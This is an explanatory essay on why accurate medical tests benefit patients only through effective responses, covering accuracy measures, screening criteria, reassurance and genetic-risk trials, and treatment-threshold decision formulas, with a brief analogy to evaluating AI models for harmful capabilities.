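# The test-treatment chain: why accurate detection needs an effective response

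## From a test result to an outcome: the steps and the terms

A test is any procedure, such as a blood assay, a scan or a questionnaire, that yields information about a present or future state. Testing changes outcomes mainly through the response, which is what people do about the result. In medicine, the response is usually a treatment. The test-treatment chain is the whole sequence from test to result, decision, response and outcome. A test's utility is the net improvement in outcomes from using it, compared with not using it or using another test. Medical writers have worried since at least the 1960s that a test can be accurate and still have very little utility.

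A patient in intensive care has spent a week on a mechanical ventilator and now has a fever. Her doctors suspect ventilator-associated pneumonia, a lung infection that patients develop while a machine breathes for them. Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests*, divide what happens next into five steps. First, the doctors give the test by drawing a sample from her lungs, from which a laboratory tries to grow bacteria. They consider the result. They combine it with other evidence, such as the fever and a chest X-ray, to reach a diagnosis. They choose a treatment. Finally, someone carries out the treatment.

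For pneumonia, the link between test result and treatment can be quite definite. In a trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues use as an illustration, every patient received broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act on many kinds of bacteria, while awaiting the test result. Doctors then adjusted the drugs to suit the bacteria in the culture if the test confirmed pneumonia, and stopped them if it was negative.

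Correctly identifying a patient's bacterium helps her if it leads her doctors to switch her to a drug that works better than her current one. An equally correct result does not help her if the first drug was already clearing the infection, if her doctors distrust the result and leave the prescription unchanged, if the result arrives too late to matter, or if no available drug works against that strain.

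Testing affects health mainly by changing clinical decisions and care, according to *Additional Patient Outcomes and Pathways in Evaluations of Testing*, a white paper from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Tests also affect patients in other ways, for example through reassurance or through injury from the procedure.

### Counting right and wrong results

Accuracy is how well a test distinguishes people who have a condition from people who do not. It takes two numbers to express because a test can make two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. A false positive is a flagged person who does not have the condition, and a false negative is a cleared person who does. Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition, so it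 is a property of the group and not of the test.

Wilson and Jungner (1968) give a worked example in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a book commissioned by the World Health Organization. The aim is to find women with anaemia, defined here as a haemoglobin level of 10 grams or less per 100 millilitres of blood. The measurement has some error, so a few anaemic women will read above 10. A screener can flag only women who read below 10 and accept missing those few, or flag everyone who reads below 12 to miss fewer. The following counts are for 100 women, 20 of them anaemic.

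| Cut-off | Anaemic, flagged | Anaemic, cleared | Not anaemic, flagged | Not anaemic, cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 g | 19 | 1 | 10 | 70 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 g | 15 | 5 | 2 | 78 | 75% | 98% |

Moving the cut-off from 10 to 12 finds four more anaemic women and flags eight more who are not anaemic. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much treatment helps the four and how much unnecessary treatment or worry harms the eight. Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) state the general condition in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*. When a new test adds treatment for people whom older tests would have cleared, the treatment must work for the additional true cases, and the benefit to them must outweigh the harm to the additional false positives.

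The meaning of a positive result depends heavily on prevalence. In the group above, with the 12-gram cut-off, 19 of the 29 flagged women are anaemic, or about two in three. Among 1,000 women of whom only 20 are anaemic, a test with the same sensitivity and specificity still flags 19 of the 20, but it also flags about 122 of the other 980, so only about 13% of the flagged women are anaemic. Wilson and Jungner suggest that where almost everybody in an area has parasitic worms, it may be better to treat the whole population without screening, since testing would only confirm, at high cost, a diagnosis that was already virtually certain.

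Prevalence also limits how many people a better test can help. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues calculate that if 20% of a group have a disease and a new test raises sensitivity by 20 percentage points, only 4% of the people tested are cases that the new test finds and the old one would miss. Everyone else with the disease gets the same result from either test.

These counts assume that each person either has the disease or doesn't. That is often true, but Wilson and Jungner observed that blood pressure, blood sugar and several other measurements seem to vary continuously across the population, with no gap between the sick and the well. Somebody then has to choose where disease begins. Wilson and Jungner suggested randomising treatment among people near the border and drawing the line according to who responds. For such conditions, nobody can say who counts as a true positive until we know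 whom the treatment helps.

### Three questions about one test

People who call a test "validated" may mean that it reliably measures what it is supposed to measure, that it identifies people with the condition, or that using it improves outcomes. In genetics, these are called analytic validity, clinical validity and clinical utility. Hayeems, Dimmock and colleagues (2020) sort the possible evidence for a test under these headings in *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing*.

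A test can measure something accurately and still miss the disease. Wilson and Jungner note that a screening programme might choose to test urine for sugar because the test is simple and cheap, but they call it inefficient because it misses large numbers of people with diabetes, and they offer blood-sugar testing as an alternative. Even a perfect measurement of urine sugar would not fix this, because urine sugar is an unreliable sign of the disease. With blood pressure, even the reliability of the measurement is in some doubt. Wilson and Jungner point out that the inflatable cuff gives only an indirect reading, that the pressure fluctuates, and that the person taking the reading makes errors.

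The third question also needs a comparison. An early framework from the US Centers for Disease Control, quoted by Hayeems and colleagues, defined clinical utility by how far a test's benefits outweigh its harms when doctors use it. The definition counts usefulness in making decisions as a benefit and compares using the test with not using it. Sensitivity and specificity don't include that comparison, so researchers can report both even for an unnecessary test.

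Regulators approve drugs for their effect on clinical outcomes but often approve tests for infectious diseases on accuracy alone, according to Claeys, Prinzi and Timbrook (2025) in *Beyond Accuracy*. When a new test reaches the market, they write, the available studies are mostly laboratory comparisons with a reference method. The review comes partly from within bioMérieux, a diagnostics company, so hostility to tests is unlikely to explain the criticism.

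### Six levels, from the image to society

The three questions show that accuracy and utility differ, but they leave out much of what happens between the second and the third. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) fills this gap with a scheme of six levels that test researchers still use. As an example, suppose surgeons are considering an operation for lung cancer and use a PET scan, which shows where in the body tissue is unusually active, to find out whether the cancer has already spread too far for surgery to help.

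1. Technical quality: the scanner produces clear images.
2. Accuracy: the people who read the images can tell the patients whose cancer has spread from the others.
3. Diagnostic thinking: the result changes what the referring doctor believes.
4. Management: the change of belief alters the plan, so that the surgeon calls off an operation.
5. Patient outcomes: patients live longer or better, or escape an operation that could not have helped them.
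6. Society: the benefits justify what the technology costs everyone.

Fryback and Thornbury call success at each lower level "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. For example, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial of this use of PET in which the scan succeeded at level 2 but not at level 4. The scans identified patients whose disease was incurable and who should not have had surgery. But the surgeons still preferred to confirm the finding with their standard operative staging, and the proportion of patients who avoided having their chests opened was no different with PET than without it.

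A chain can also fail higher up. In a trial of MRI and CT for low back pain, cited by Staub and colleagues, imaging made doctors significantly more confident in their diagnoses (level 3) but did not change their treatment plans (level 4). MRI for women with breast cancer does reach level 4, because it finds sites of cancer that conventional imaging misses, and some women have more extensive surgery as a result. In 2012, Staub and colleagues were not sure that the larger operations improved the women's health, and they noted that women with false positive findings could lose healthy tissue unnecessarily. A study that recorded only how often MRI changed the surgical plan would have shown that the test often affected treatment, but not that it was useful to patients.

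More accurate detection sometimes does benefit patients. Doctors look for early bladder cancer by passing a viewing instrument into the bladder. In one version of this procedure, fluorescence cystoscopy, abnormal tissue glows. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial that compared it with white light alone. With fluorescence, doctors found and treated substantially more lesions at the first diagnosis, and the cancer came back significantly less often. The doctors could treat what they found effectively during the same period of care.

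The claim that each lower level is necessary is less secure. Hayeems and colleagues accept it for the first three levels but argue that, beyond those, a genetic test can succeed at one level independently of the others. For example, sequencing may explain a child's illness and alert relatives to their own risk without changing the child's treatment. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues also say that a new test can improve health without being more accurate, since it may be safer than the old one. It seems best to treat the levels as a description of one route, in which information improves outcomes by improving decisions. The order holds fairly well along that route, and researchers have found it easy to reuse. *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, a survey of 100 commercial products, adapts the six levels to sort the evidence on software that reads medical images.

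### Screening and the need for an accepted treatment

The patient on the ventilator was already ill, and her doctors had to do something. Screening, by contrast, tests apparently well people to find those who probably have a disease. Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for deciding when screening is worthwhile. Only two concern the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the population. The second principle is that "There should be an accepted treatment for patients with recognized disease." The third requires that facilities for diagnosis and treatment be available, and the eighth requires an agreed policy on whom to treat.

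They write that the ability to treat the condition adequately is "perhaps the most important" of all the criteria, and base this on the old medical rule against doing harm. If earlier treatment doesn't improve the prognosis, a person diagnosed through screening gains nothing and learns of the disease sooner than necessary, which may itself be a harm. Their example is lung cancer. Mass chest X-rays could find tumours before people reported any symptoms, but in at least one survey these patients' outlook was little if any better than that of patients who had gone to a doctor because they felt ill.

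Wilson and Jungner knew that "accepted" is a weaker word than "effective". They thought doctors had an ethical duty to offer the accepted treatment for established disease, whether or not anybody had proved its value. They were willing to support the search for unnoticed diabetes on this basis, though they admitted that nobody knew whether early treatment altered its course. For borderline conditions, they wanted controlled studies before any programme alerted people to their results. They also saw that it could become too late to do such studies. Once most doctors believe that early treatment helps, withholding it from a comparison group looks unethical, and beliefs about the treatment then pass into what they called "the realm of folklore".

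Later guidance goes beyond requiring an accepted treatment. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *Screening, case finding and prevention principles* calls for evidence that screening itself improves mortality, morbidity or quality of life, and that its benefits outweigh the harm. The evidence must therefore cover the whole chain, not just the treatment, because a treatment that works well in patients who come forward with symptoms may still do little for people whose disease is found years earlier by screening.

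The same chain applies to evaluating an AI model. A developer tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, considers the result alongside other evidence, judges how large the risk is, chooses a safeguard or a limit on the model's release, and puts it into effect. An accurate evaluation reduces harm only to the extent that the later steps work.

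## The argument, premise by premise

The case for judging tests by the responses they lead to rests on a short argument:

1. Information alone does not alter the disease.
2. So a test result changes the outcome only if somebody acts differently because of it.
3. The new action must be better for the people concerned than what they would otherwise have received.

Therefore, accurate detection without an effective response yields no benefit.

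Acting differently includes doing less. A doctor who stops a patient's antibiotics after a negative culture has responded to the result just as much as one who prescribes a new drug.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. To benefit from something is to end up better off than one otherwise would have, so an action that is no better than the alternative cannot be a benefit. Evidence is needed to judge whether a particular treatment is better than the alternative. The other two premises are empirical. The word "so" makes the second look like a deduction from the first, but it follows only if the disease is all that matters to the patient and the result is the only part of testing that can affect her. Neither is quite true, since results can frighten or comfort people and procedures can injure them. The conclusion follows from the second and third premises, so most of the doubt about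 the argument is about whether results can help people without anyone acting on them.

Medical researchers use versions of this argument. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) write in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* that estimates of genetic risk will improve health only if people act on them and the action changes the course of the disease.

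### When belief affects the body

The first premise, that a test result does not improve health by itself, is hard to doubt for bacterial pneumonia, because telling a patient her result does not kill the bacteria. But appetite, stamina and pain depend partly on what a person expects, so learning a result might change them without any treatment.

Alia Crum, Bradley Turnwald and their colleagues at Stanford tested this by randomly assigning people genetic results, regardless of their real genes. According to Stanford News (2018), people told they were genetically prone to obesity or low exercise capacity had different physical responses to a meal or to exercise. Crum concluded that genetic information can change a person's actual risk. That may be so, but a changed response to one meal does not by itself show a change in disease.

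A later experiment by Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026), *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*, found less of an effect. The researchers took mouth swabs from 76 healthy young adults and pretended to analyse their DNA. They told one group that their genes made them very susceptible to stress, another that their susceptibility was low, and a third that their susceptibility was low but their risk of diabetes was high. Everyone then gave a mock job-interview speech and counted backwards from 2043 in steps of 17 in front of two unresponsive judges. The people who believed they were susceptible to stress felt more worried and restless than the others, but their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones did not differ significantly. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small bodily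 effect.

Both experiments used false results, so the effects they found came from what people believed, not from accurate measurement. This suggests a way to sort the effects of testing in general. Suppose a laboratory shuffled its reports so that each patient received somebody else's, and nobody noticed. Any benefit that remained would not depend on the test's accuracy.

### The procedure, its speed and doctors' confidence

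Some effects of testing would clearly occur even if nobody read the result. To find out whether early breast cancer has spread, surgeons can remove the lymph nodes in the armpit, or they can do a sentinel node biopsy, which removes only the first node or nodes into which the tumour drains. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues report that the smaller operation leaves far fewer women with a swollen arm, numbness or a build-up of fluid.

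Procedures can also do harm directly. The AHRQ white paper mentions that colonoscopy can perforate the bowel and that angiography of the brain, an X-ray of its blood vessels, can cause permanent neurological damage. It also describes a test that seems to work as a treatment. Doctors investigate infertility by injecting a contrast fluid and X-raying the womb and fallopian tubes. A systematic review found that women who received an oil-based fluid were significantly more likely to become pregnant than women who received a water-based one. The doctors' later decisions did not explain the difference.

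These cases show that a test can help in ways other than through its result. This does not contradict the second premise, which is only about results.

A fast result helps only if somebody uses it. In a trial of patients with ventilator-associated pneumonia, a rapid test took an average of 2.8 fewer days than the standard test to show which antibiotics would work. Patients given the rapid test had fewer days of fever, fewer bouts of diarrhoea and fewer days on the ventilator. In another trial that Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe, doctors added a fast genetic test for viruses and bacteria to the usual analysis of swabs from patients with chest infections. Treatment began no earlier, because the doctors were unwilling to rely on the fast test and waited for the slower bacterial results.

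Doctors' confidence also affects patients through what doctors do. Doctors referred more patients for coronary angiography, a more invasive test, after inconclusive exercise tests of the heart than after ultrasound tests. Surgeons planning operations on narrowed arteries felt surer of their plans with one kind of image than with another, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues think such confidence can affect how well surgery goes. A doctor who fears a malpractice claim may order more tests before changing a treatment, and patients suffer if those tests are harmful or cause delay. In all these cases the test affects patients by altering their care, as the second premise requires. But two tests with the same sensitivity and specificity can still differ in utility, because one is faster or easier to trust.

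### What patients make of being tested

Patients' own perceptions are a more serious difficulty. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues describe a trial in which people with acute chest pain of uncertain cause went for diagnosis to either a specialist chest-pain unit or an ordinary emergency department. The two groups received equivalent treatment and had similar rates of heart problems afterwards, yet the patients from the specialist unit rated their health significantly better. The suggested explanation is a diagnostic placebo effect, in which an impression of thorough investigation makes people feel healthier. The specialist unit's different staff and surroundings may also explain some of the improvement. Still, these patients seem to have benefited without any difference in treatment.

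With back pain, testing had the opposite effect. Patients who had an X-ray reported more pain and poorer health than those who had only a standard consultation. X-rays often show harmless irregularities of the spine, and Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues suggest that seeing these gave people an explanation for their pain and encouraged them to behave as if they were ill. The irregularities were real, so a more accurate X-ray would not have helped.

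Doctors often order tests to reassure patients, so reassurance would be a large exception to the second premise if normal results reliably provided it. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, collected 14 randomised trials that compared testing with no initial testing in adults whose symptoms probably did not mean serious disease. The trials included 3,828 patients. Eight of the trials were about indigestion, three about back pain, and one each about chest pain, headache and palpitations.

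In the results below, an odds ratio under 1 means the outcome was less common among tested patients. The anxiety figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more anxiety among tested patients.

| Outcome | Trials | Effect of testing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about serious illness, after three months | 3 | Odds ratio 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
| General anxiety, within three months | 2 | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.28 |
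| General anxiety, after three months | 2 | 0.21 | −0.02 to 0.44 |
| Persistent symptoms, after three months | 10 | Odds ratio 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Later visits to a primary care doctor | 9 | Odds ratio 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.96 |

Only the last row shows a significant benefit, and Rolfe and Burton obtained it after excluding two trials whose results were far from the rest. Even then, doctors would have to test 16 people with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one repeat visit.

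The estimate for symptoms is fairly precise, but the interval for worry is wide enough to include a useful reduction. In the trials of endoscopy for indigestion, between 10% and 66% of the patients assigned to no initial testing had an endoscopy later, which would have shrunk any difference between the groups. The trials therefore give little support to the widespread belief that normal results usually reassure people for long, though they don't rule out lasting reassurance for some.

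Rolfe and Burton think the relief is real but brief. Observational studies suggest that worries can return within hours of a normal result, whereas the trials measured worry after weeks or months. In one back-pain trial, patients said they would pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, although having the X-ray made no detectable difference to their worry. They may have valued the short relief. The harm from the X-ray in that trial may also have been short-lived. At the earlier follow-up, 74% of the X-rayed patients still had pain, compared with 65% of the others. Later the figures were 65% and 67%.

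Explanation may make reassurance last longer. AHRQ describes a study in which some patients having an exercise test of the heart received more information about what normal findings mean. A month after a normal test, these patients felt more reassured than the others, and fewer of them had chest pain or were taking heart drugs. Everyone had taken the same test, so the improvement came from the extra information the staff provided.

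### Do people act on their own risks?

Sometimes the person who takes the test is also the one who has to respond. A genetic testing company may tell a smoker that she has a high inherited risk of lung cancer, hoping she will quit. Some people have predicted that such news would motivate customers more than other warnings because it is about their own DNA. Others have feared that it would make customers fatalistic and less likely to change.

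Hollands and colleagues found little evidence for either prediction in their 2016 review of 18 controlled studies. In each study, some participants received genetic risk estimates for diseases they could make less likely by changing their behaviour. Among 2,663 smokers in six studies, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35), where a ratio above 1 would mean that smokers given genetic estimates were more likely to quit. The effect on physical activity was also close to zero. The effect on diet was 0.12 standard deviations, and its confidence interval just touched zero, so a small improvement is possible. The information did not seem to make people anxious or depressed, though few studies had checked.

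Hollands and colleagues rated most of this evidence as low quality. Only four of the 18 studies had a low risk of bias, and many relied on people's own reports of how they behaved. One of the six activity studies used a monitor instead. It appears to be the trial later published as *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, which recruited 569 healthy middle-aged adults in the east of England. Some received only lifestyle advice, and others also received a genetic or phenotypic estimate of their risk of type 2 diabetes. After eight weeks, the genetic estimate had made no significant difference to how much they moved, and the confidence interval excluded an effect as large as the trial was designed to detect.

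Better genetics has not obviously changed this. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many gene variants. In *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025) randomised 3,177 Finnish adults to receive estimates of their risk of diabetes and heart disease with or without polygenic scores, which used millions of variants. About 80 days later, the two groups reported similar exercise, drinking and diet, and about 9% of each had sought medical attention because of the results. However, 62% of participants had dropped out before the main follow-up survey and 87% before the question about medical attention. The comparison also shows only what the scores add to ordinary risk estimates.

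Pictures may change people's behaviour more than probabilities do. *Visualising health risks with medical imaging for changing recipients' health behaviours* (Hollands, Usher-Smith and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 trials with 9,248 participants, some of whom saw images of their own bodies, such as an ultrasound scan of a diseased artery. Those who saw their images were about 11% more likely to reduce or give up smoking, and their diet, activity and dental hygiene improved modestly. Most of this evidence was of low certainty. In two Portuguese trials, dental patients with inflamed gums had the same kind of consultation with or without photographs of their mouths. Everyone present already knew about the inflammation, so the photographs mostly served to persuade.

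People may also respond more readily when there is a definite medical step to take. Earlier reviews, which included non-randomised studies of families with hereditary cancers, found more screening and preventive surgery among people who learned they carried a risky variant. But a large, well-conducted trial of genetic risk information for bowel cancer found no effect on whether people went for screening.

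Even when people act, the third premise still has to hold. In a trial of 162 people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease, some of whom received genetic results, those who learned that they carried a risky variant were more likely than those who learned that they did not to report taking medicines or vitamins to reduce their risk. If the pills did not lower the risk, the carriers did not benefit from taking them. A trial of home blood-sugar monitoring for type 2 diabetes, which AHRQ describes, had a more worrying result. After a year, patients who measured their own blood sugar had no better control of it than patients who did not, and they scored 6 points higher on a 100-point depression scale.

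### The value of knowing

The benefits discussed so far have mostly been medical, but people also want to know about diseases that no one can prevent. Huntington's disease gradually destroys parts of the brain, and symptoms usually begin in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the variant that causes it, and a genetic test can tell a healthy young adult whether she has. Hollands and colleagues left Huntington's disease out of their 2016 review because there was no known way to reduce the risk. If utility meant only better health, a test for the disease would seem pointless.

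Many people would disagree. A woman who knows she carries the variant can decide whether to have children, choose work she can leave early, save for her care, and do what she most wants to do while she is well. A man who learns early that he has Alzheimer's disease can choose who will manage his money while he still can. People may also welcome an explanation even when it doesn't help them plan. AHRQ gives the example of people who have had a blood clot and then learn that they have an inherited tendency to clotting. The diagnosis explains the clot, although there is no solid evidence that it improves their treatment. Geneticists call such non-medical benefits personal utility.

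Personal utility can also be negative. Some women who learned they carried a variant linked to breast cancer reported disrupted family relationships and guilt about passing it on to their children. People may also face discrimination at work or trouble getting insurance. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which carriers of a risk variant for Alzheimer's disease did worse on memory tests if they knew they carried it. However, AHRQ notes that the worst psychological effects often appear among women who decline an offered genetic test. These women may have been more distressed to begin with, so this does not show that taking the test would have helped them.

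A defender of the original argument can reply that planning is also a response. The woman with the Huntington's variant has received a result, made a decision and acted on it, and she differs from the pneumonia patient only in that her action isn't a medical treatment. The third premise applies to her as well, because her new plan has to serve her better than the one she would have followed without the test. But a laboratory mistake could lead her to give up having children for no reason, and the knowledge may do little for her if she can't afford to leave her job.

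This reply is right about planning, but extending it much further would make the claim trivial. If relief, understanding and any other change that follows a result count as responses, then the claim that a test helps only through a response just means that a test helps only if it has some effect. That is true by definition, so no trial could count against it. For the claim to be testable, a response must be something that a person does, or stops doing, because of the result. Rewriting a will is then a response, and feeling relieved is not. An observer can check whether the response happened and can ask whether it left the person better off.

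With the definition fixed, some exceptions remain. Suppose the woman learns that she does not carry the Huntington's variant. She may change none of her plans and still live for decades without dread. If the laboratory had shuffled its reports, just as many people would have gone home relieved, but some of them would have been carriers, whose relief would have ended when the symptoms began. An accurate test gives relief to the people for whom it can last, and this benefit requires nobody to act. People who value knowing the truth about themselves for its own sake also benefit from accuracy without acting on the result. The original conclusion, that accurate detection without a response yields no benefit, is therefore too strong.

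### Knowledge that helps other people

A result that does nothing for the person tested may still help someone else. The BARCODE1 study, for example, gives participants polygenic scores for prostate cancer and invites those at higher risk for screening. It aims to find out whether screening should use scores this way, and the answer could matter to many men who never took part. *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, which is based on interviews, identifies "mutual benefit" as its first theme. Hollands and colleagues also point out that the main purpose of searching for gene variants linked to disease is to find better treatments. A variant that is useless for changing behaviour today could still lead researchers to a drug.

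Knowledge gained for research is a real benefit, but mostly to later patients, and the third premise is about "the people concerned". A doctor who offers a test should be able to say who those people are. It would be misleading to tell a patient that a test is likely to help her when the people likely to benefit are strangers twenty years from now. Those later patients also depend on a response, since they benefit only if the research produces a treatment that works or leads doctors to abandon one that does not.

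### The claim that survives

Testing can help people through the procedure itself, the experience of being investigated, and relief or understanding. None of these reduces the harm of a disease by detecting it correctly. The oil-based fluid that helped women become pregnant would have worked just as well if their X-rays had been mixed up. An accurate all-clear for Huntington's disease relieves a woman's fear but doesn't change what will happen to her brain.

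The narrower claim is that a test's accuracy can reduce a condition's harm only through an effective response. The response can be a treatment, a decision to withhold one, a change of habits or a plan for the years ahead. The patient, her doctor or someone who later treats other patients may carry it out. A trial would count against this claim if it showed that true results slow a disease more than false results that people believe equally firmly, even when nobody behaves differently. The experiments with invented genetic results give no reason to expect that, since false information was enough to produce the effects they found.

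## What a test can be worth, in numbers

If accuracy can reduce harm only through a response, a test's value must depend on factors that accuracy studies don't measure, including how much treatment helps people who have the condition, how much it harms people who don't, and how often anyone acts on a positive result. A short formula combines these factors.

Suppose doctors would treat nobody without the test, and with it they treat some of the people it flags. Besides sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the formula needs five quantities:

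- p is the prevalence of the condition in the group.
- B is the net benefit of treating one person who has the condition, after subtracting side effects.
- H is the net harm of treating one person who does not have it.
- a is the chance that a positive result leads to treatment.
- T is the cost of testing one person.

B, H and T must be measured in the same unit, such as deaths or years of healthy life. T includes any injury from the procedure, and relief at a normal result would reduce T.

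Now choose one person from the group at random. The chance that she has the condition, that the test flags her and that her doctors then treat her is p × Se × a, and in that case she gains B. The chance that she does not have the condition but her doctors treat her anyway is (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × a, and in that case she loses H. Everyone else ends up as they would have without the test. The average value of testing one person is therefore

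V = a × [p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H] − T

If B or a is zero, V cannot be positive, however accurate the test is. The same reasoning applies outside medicine, for example when the response is a safeguard on an AI model.

The formula assumes that doctors are equally likely to act on true and false positives. Doctors who weigh a result against other evidence may act on a larger share of true positives than of false ones, which would make the test worth somewhat more.

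### Ten thousand people

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 200 have a disease that kills half of them if nobody treats it. A test with a sensitivity of 80% detects 160 of the 200, and doctors act on 75% of positive results, so they treat 120 people who have the disease. Without treatment, 60 of the 120 would die. Treatment prevents 40% of these deaths, or 24.

Suppose also that the test has a specificity of 95% and that the treatment kills 1% of the healthy people who receive it. The test flags 490 of the 9,800 healthy people. Doctors treat about 368 of them, and three or four die. The programme still prevents about 20 deaths overall. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

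| Change | Deaths averted among cases | Deaths caused among non-cases | Net deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 3.7 | 20.3 |
| Perfect sensitivity | 30 | 3.7 | 26.3 |
| Perfect specificity | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Doctors act on every positive result | 32 | 4.9 | 27.1 |
| Treatment twice as effective | 48 | 3.7 | 44.3 |
| Treatment useless | 0 | 3.7 | −3.7 |

The 24 deaths averted are the product of 100 expected deaths, 80% sensitivity, 75% follow-through and a 40% treatment effect. Because these are multiplied together, raising any one of the three percentages by a tenth of its current value averts another 2.4 deaths. The treatment effect has the most room to improve. It could rise to two and a half times its current value, while sensitivity can rise by only a quarter and follow-through by a third. If the treatment effect stayed at 40%, 60 of the 100 people would still die even with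 a perfect test that doctors always acted on.

The formula gives the size of each gain but not the time or money needed to achieve it, so it does not show that a health service with this test should fund drug research. Doubling the effect of a treatment may take decades, while phoning patients who have not come back for their results might raise follow-through within a month.

If the treatment cut deaths among cases by less than about 6%, instead of 40%, the programme would kill more people than it saved. Even with a 40% cut, the programme lowers the death rate in the whole group only from 1% to about 0.8%, which is one reason trials of tests need so many participants.

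### How likely must the disease be?

A doctor who treats a patient without knowing for certain that she is ill is making a bet. If the probability of disease is q, treatment brings an expected gain of q × B and an expected loss of (1 − q) × H. The two are equal when

q = H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which it is better to treat and below which it is better not to. Pauker and Kassirer (1975) proposed it in *Therapeutic Decision Making* as a guide for doctors who are still unsure after doing all the appropriate investigations.

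In the example, treating a case prevents 0.2 deaths on average and treating a non-case causes 0.01, so the threshold is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%. Only 2% of the group have the disease, so treating everybody would save 40 people and kill 98. After the test, about 25% of the flagged people have the disease and about 0.4% of the cleared people do. The test is useful because its two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

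A weaker treatment raises the threshold. If treatment cut deaths by 4% instead of 40%, the threshold would be 33%, and treating the flagged people would no longer be justified, because only 25% of them are ill. If it cut deaths by 0.4%, the threshold would be 83%. As B falls to zero, the threshold rises to 100%. At that point, the doctor would have to be certain of the diagnosis to avoid doing harm on average, and even then treatment would not benefit the patient.

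The 1975 rule applies once testing is over. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two more thresholds for deciding whether to test at all. The doctor should test only if the probability of disease lies between them. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify testing or treatment. Above the upper "test-treatment" threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing.

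Both follow from comparing the value of testing with that of the alternatives. If doctors always act on the result, testing beats treating nobody when p is above

[(1 − Sp) × H + T] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

and testing beats treating everybody when p is below

[Sp × H − T] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

With the numbers above, a harmless test is worthwhile only when prevalence is between the two thresholds of about 0.3% and 19%. Above 19%, even people who tested negative would have more than a 4.8% chance of disease, so doctors should treat them too, and the result would make no difference. If the test killed one person in 1,000, the range would narrow to between about 0.9% and 17%. If it killed more than about seven in 1,000, testing would not be worthwhile at any prevalence.

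To be sure that a patient had herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, doctors in the 1980s had to take a biopsy of the brain. Without treatment, the disease often killed patients or left lasting neurological damage. The drug vidarabine worked but was toxic. Trikalinos, Siebert and Lau (2009), in *Decision-Analytic Modeling to Evaluate Benefits and Harms of Medical Tests*, recall that even experienced specialists found it extremely hard to weigh these risks and benefits, and that analysts worked out thresholds for choosing between biopsy, immediate treatment and no treatment.

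The method has well-known weaknesses. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, note that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to put numbers on how good or bad an outcome would be. They think this kind of analysis is easier to accept for health programmes than for individual patients. They also note that the 1975 model assumes a well-defined, effective treatment exists. A doctor who bases the value of B on a belief about the treatment rather than on evidence can therefore apply the rule correctly and still do no good.

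### The most that any test could be worth

So far the comparison has mostly been with treating nobody. That is the wrong comparison when doctors would otherwise treat everybody, as they did with broad-spectrum antibiotics for suspected pneumonia. A negative result is then the one that changes what happens, by sparing people a treatment they do not need. If a now stands for the chance that doctors withhold treatment after a negative result, the value of testing is

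V = a × [(1 − p) × Sp × H − p × (1 − Se) × B] − T

To find the most that any test could be worth, suppose that it is free and perfect and that doctors always act on it. If the best policy without it is to treat nobody, the test lets doctors treat every case and no one else, and it is worth p × B. If the best policy without it is to treat everybody, the test spares every non-case, and it is worth (1 − p) × H. The best policy is whichever leaves less to gain, so the perfect test is worth the smaller of the two:

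min(p × B, (1 − p) × H)

In the group of 10,000, this comes to 40 deaths. It is largest when the prevalence equals the treatment threshold, where the choice between treating everybody and nobody is hardest.

A test is therefore worthless if no treatment helps (B is zero), because there is no reason to find the cases, or if the treatment has no harms or costs (H is zero), because everyone should have it. Few treatments have an H of exactly zero, since even a harmless pill costs money, but H can be small enough that testing isn't worthwhile. In the example, with doctors acting on every result, treating all 10,000 people without testing would be better if the treatment killed fewer than about one in 1,160 of those without the disease. A test's value is also close to zero when almost everybody has the disease, as in Wilson and Jungner's example of parasitic worms.

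Trikalinos and colleagues describe a case where both B and H were small. An evidence report used a decision model to assess whether PET scans should guide the care of people with suspected Alzheimer's disease. The drugs available at the time did little good and little harm, so the analysts concluded that routine scanning was not justified. Scanning became attractive only when they modeled a hypothetical treatment that was effective but toxic. An effective and harmless drug would not have strengthened the case for scanning, since doctors could have given it to everyone they suspected of having the disease.

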